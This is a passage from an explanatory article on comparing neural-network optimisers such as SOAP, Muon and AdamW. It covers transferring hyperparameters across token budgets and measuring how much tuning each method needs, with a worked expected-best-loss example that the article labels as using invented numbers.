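
A second experiment in the same paper supports a weaker claim. Dang and colleagues tuned each optimiser with a batch of 256,000 tokens and a budget of eight tokens per parameter, then trained it on budgets from one to 24 tokens per parameter. For a budget r times as large, they multiplied the learning rate by r^(−0.32) and the matrix weight decay by r^(−0.16) instead of retuning. This rule combines the results of Bjorck and colleagues with those of *Power Lines*, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown it to be the best across token budgets or optimisers.

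They used the resulting curves to estimate how much compute larger batches waste. With 2 million tokens per batch, SOAP reached a loss that its own curve reaches with 61% less compute. For AdamW, the figure was 81%. Both estimates depend on the parts of the curves below eight tokens per parameter, where nobody had retuned the runs. Better settings there would lower the curves and increase the estimated waste. But the large-batch runs also used transferred settings, and retuning those would reduce it. The percentages therefore reflect both the optimisers and the rules used to transfer their settings.

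Shampoo still had the lowest loss at 2 million tokens, which gives some support to the first experiment. At 256,000 tokens, Muon's lead over SOAP of 0.001 bits per byte is too small to count, given that it comes from a single seed and Muon had 47 tuning runs compared with SOAP's 23.

### When needing less tuning is an advantage

Rejecting every comparison that lacks exhaustive tuning would be unreasonable. Even Wen and colleagues lacked the compute for full sweeps for every optimiser at 1.2 billion parameters. Many users also run a method with its default settings, so they will get the gain measured at those settings. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) allows for this by comparing optimisers at several tuning budgets, starting with a single run.

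A comparison of fully tuned optimisers doesn't show how much tuning each one needs, and a method that needs less could save many training runs. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, Muon needed only its learning rate retuned as the model and token budget changed, while AdamW also needed its warmup, weight decay and batch size retuned. This result depends on their definition of stability, which counts a hyperparameter as stable if one value stays within 0.0064 of the best loss across all these changes.

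To measure this advantage, Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected result of the best model found, as a function of the tuning budget. Researchers don't need to repeat the search at every budget. They can try n random settings once and calculate how well a search with only k of them would have done. With the losses sorted from lowest, L₁, to highest, Lₙ, the average best loss over all subsets of k runs is

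Σ_i L_i·C(n − i, k − 1)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

Suppose that five random settings give losses of 2.90, 2.98, 3.06, 3.14 and 3.22 for method E, and 2.94, 2.95, 2.96, 2.97 and 2.98 for method F. (These numbers are invented, and a real study would need many more than five.)

| Tuning runs | Expected best loss, method E | Expected best loss, method F |
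|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.060 | **2.960** |
| 2 | 2.980 | **2.950** |
| 3 | **2.940** | 2.945 |
| 4 | **2.916** | 2.942 |
| 5 | **2.900** | 2.940 |

A paper that reported only the best runs would show E ahead by 0.04, but F is better for anyone who can do only one or two runs. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues showed that the original estimator of Dodge and colleagues is biased and can give poor confidence intervals, and they derived an unbiased estimator. The formula above avoids the bias by never counting the same run twice in a subset.

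The curve also depends on the range from which researchers draw the settings. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, therefore treat that range as part of the optimiser and use the same one for every task. On nine tasks, they found that Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even at large budgets. Tuning additional settings became more useful as the budget grew.

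Choi and colleagues asked a different question, which is why their advice to tune all of Adam's settings seems to conflict with this. They wanted the best result each optimiser could reach, and chose each optimiser's search range separately for each task. With those ranges, fewer than 20 runs were often enough. That figure leaves out the earlier runs they used to choose the ranges, which a new user would also need. A fair curve of performance against tuning budget should count them.
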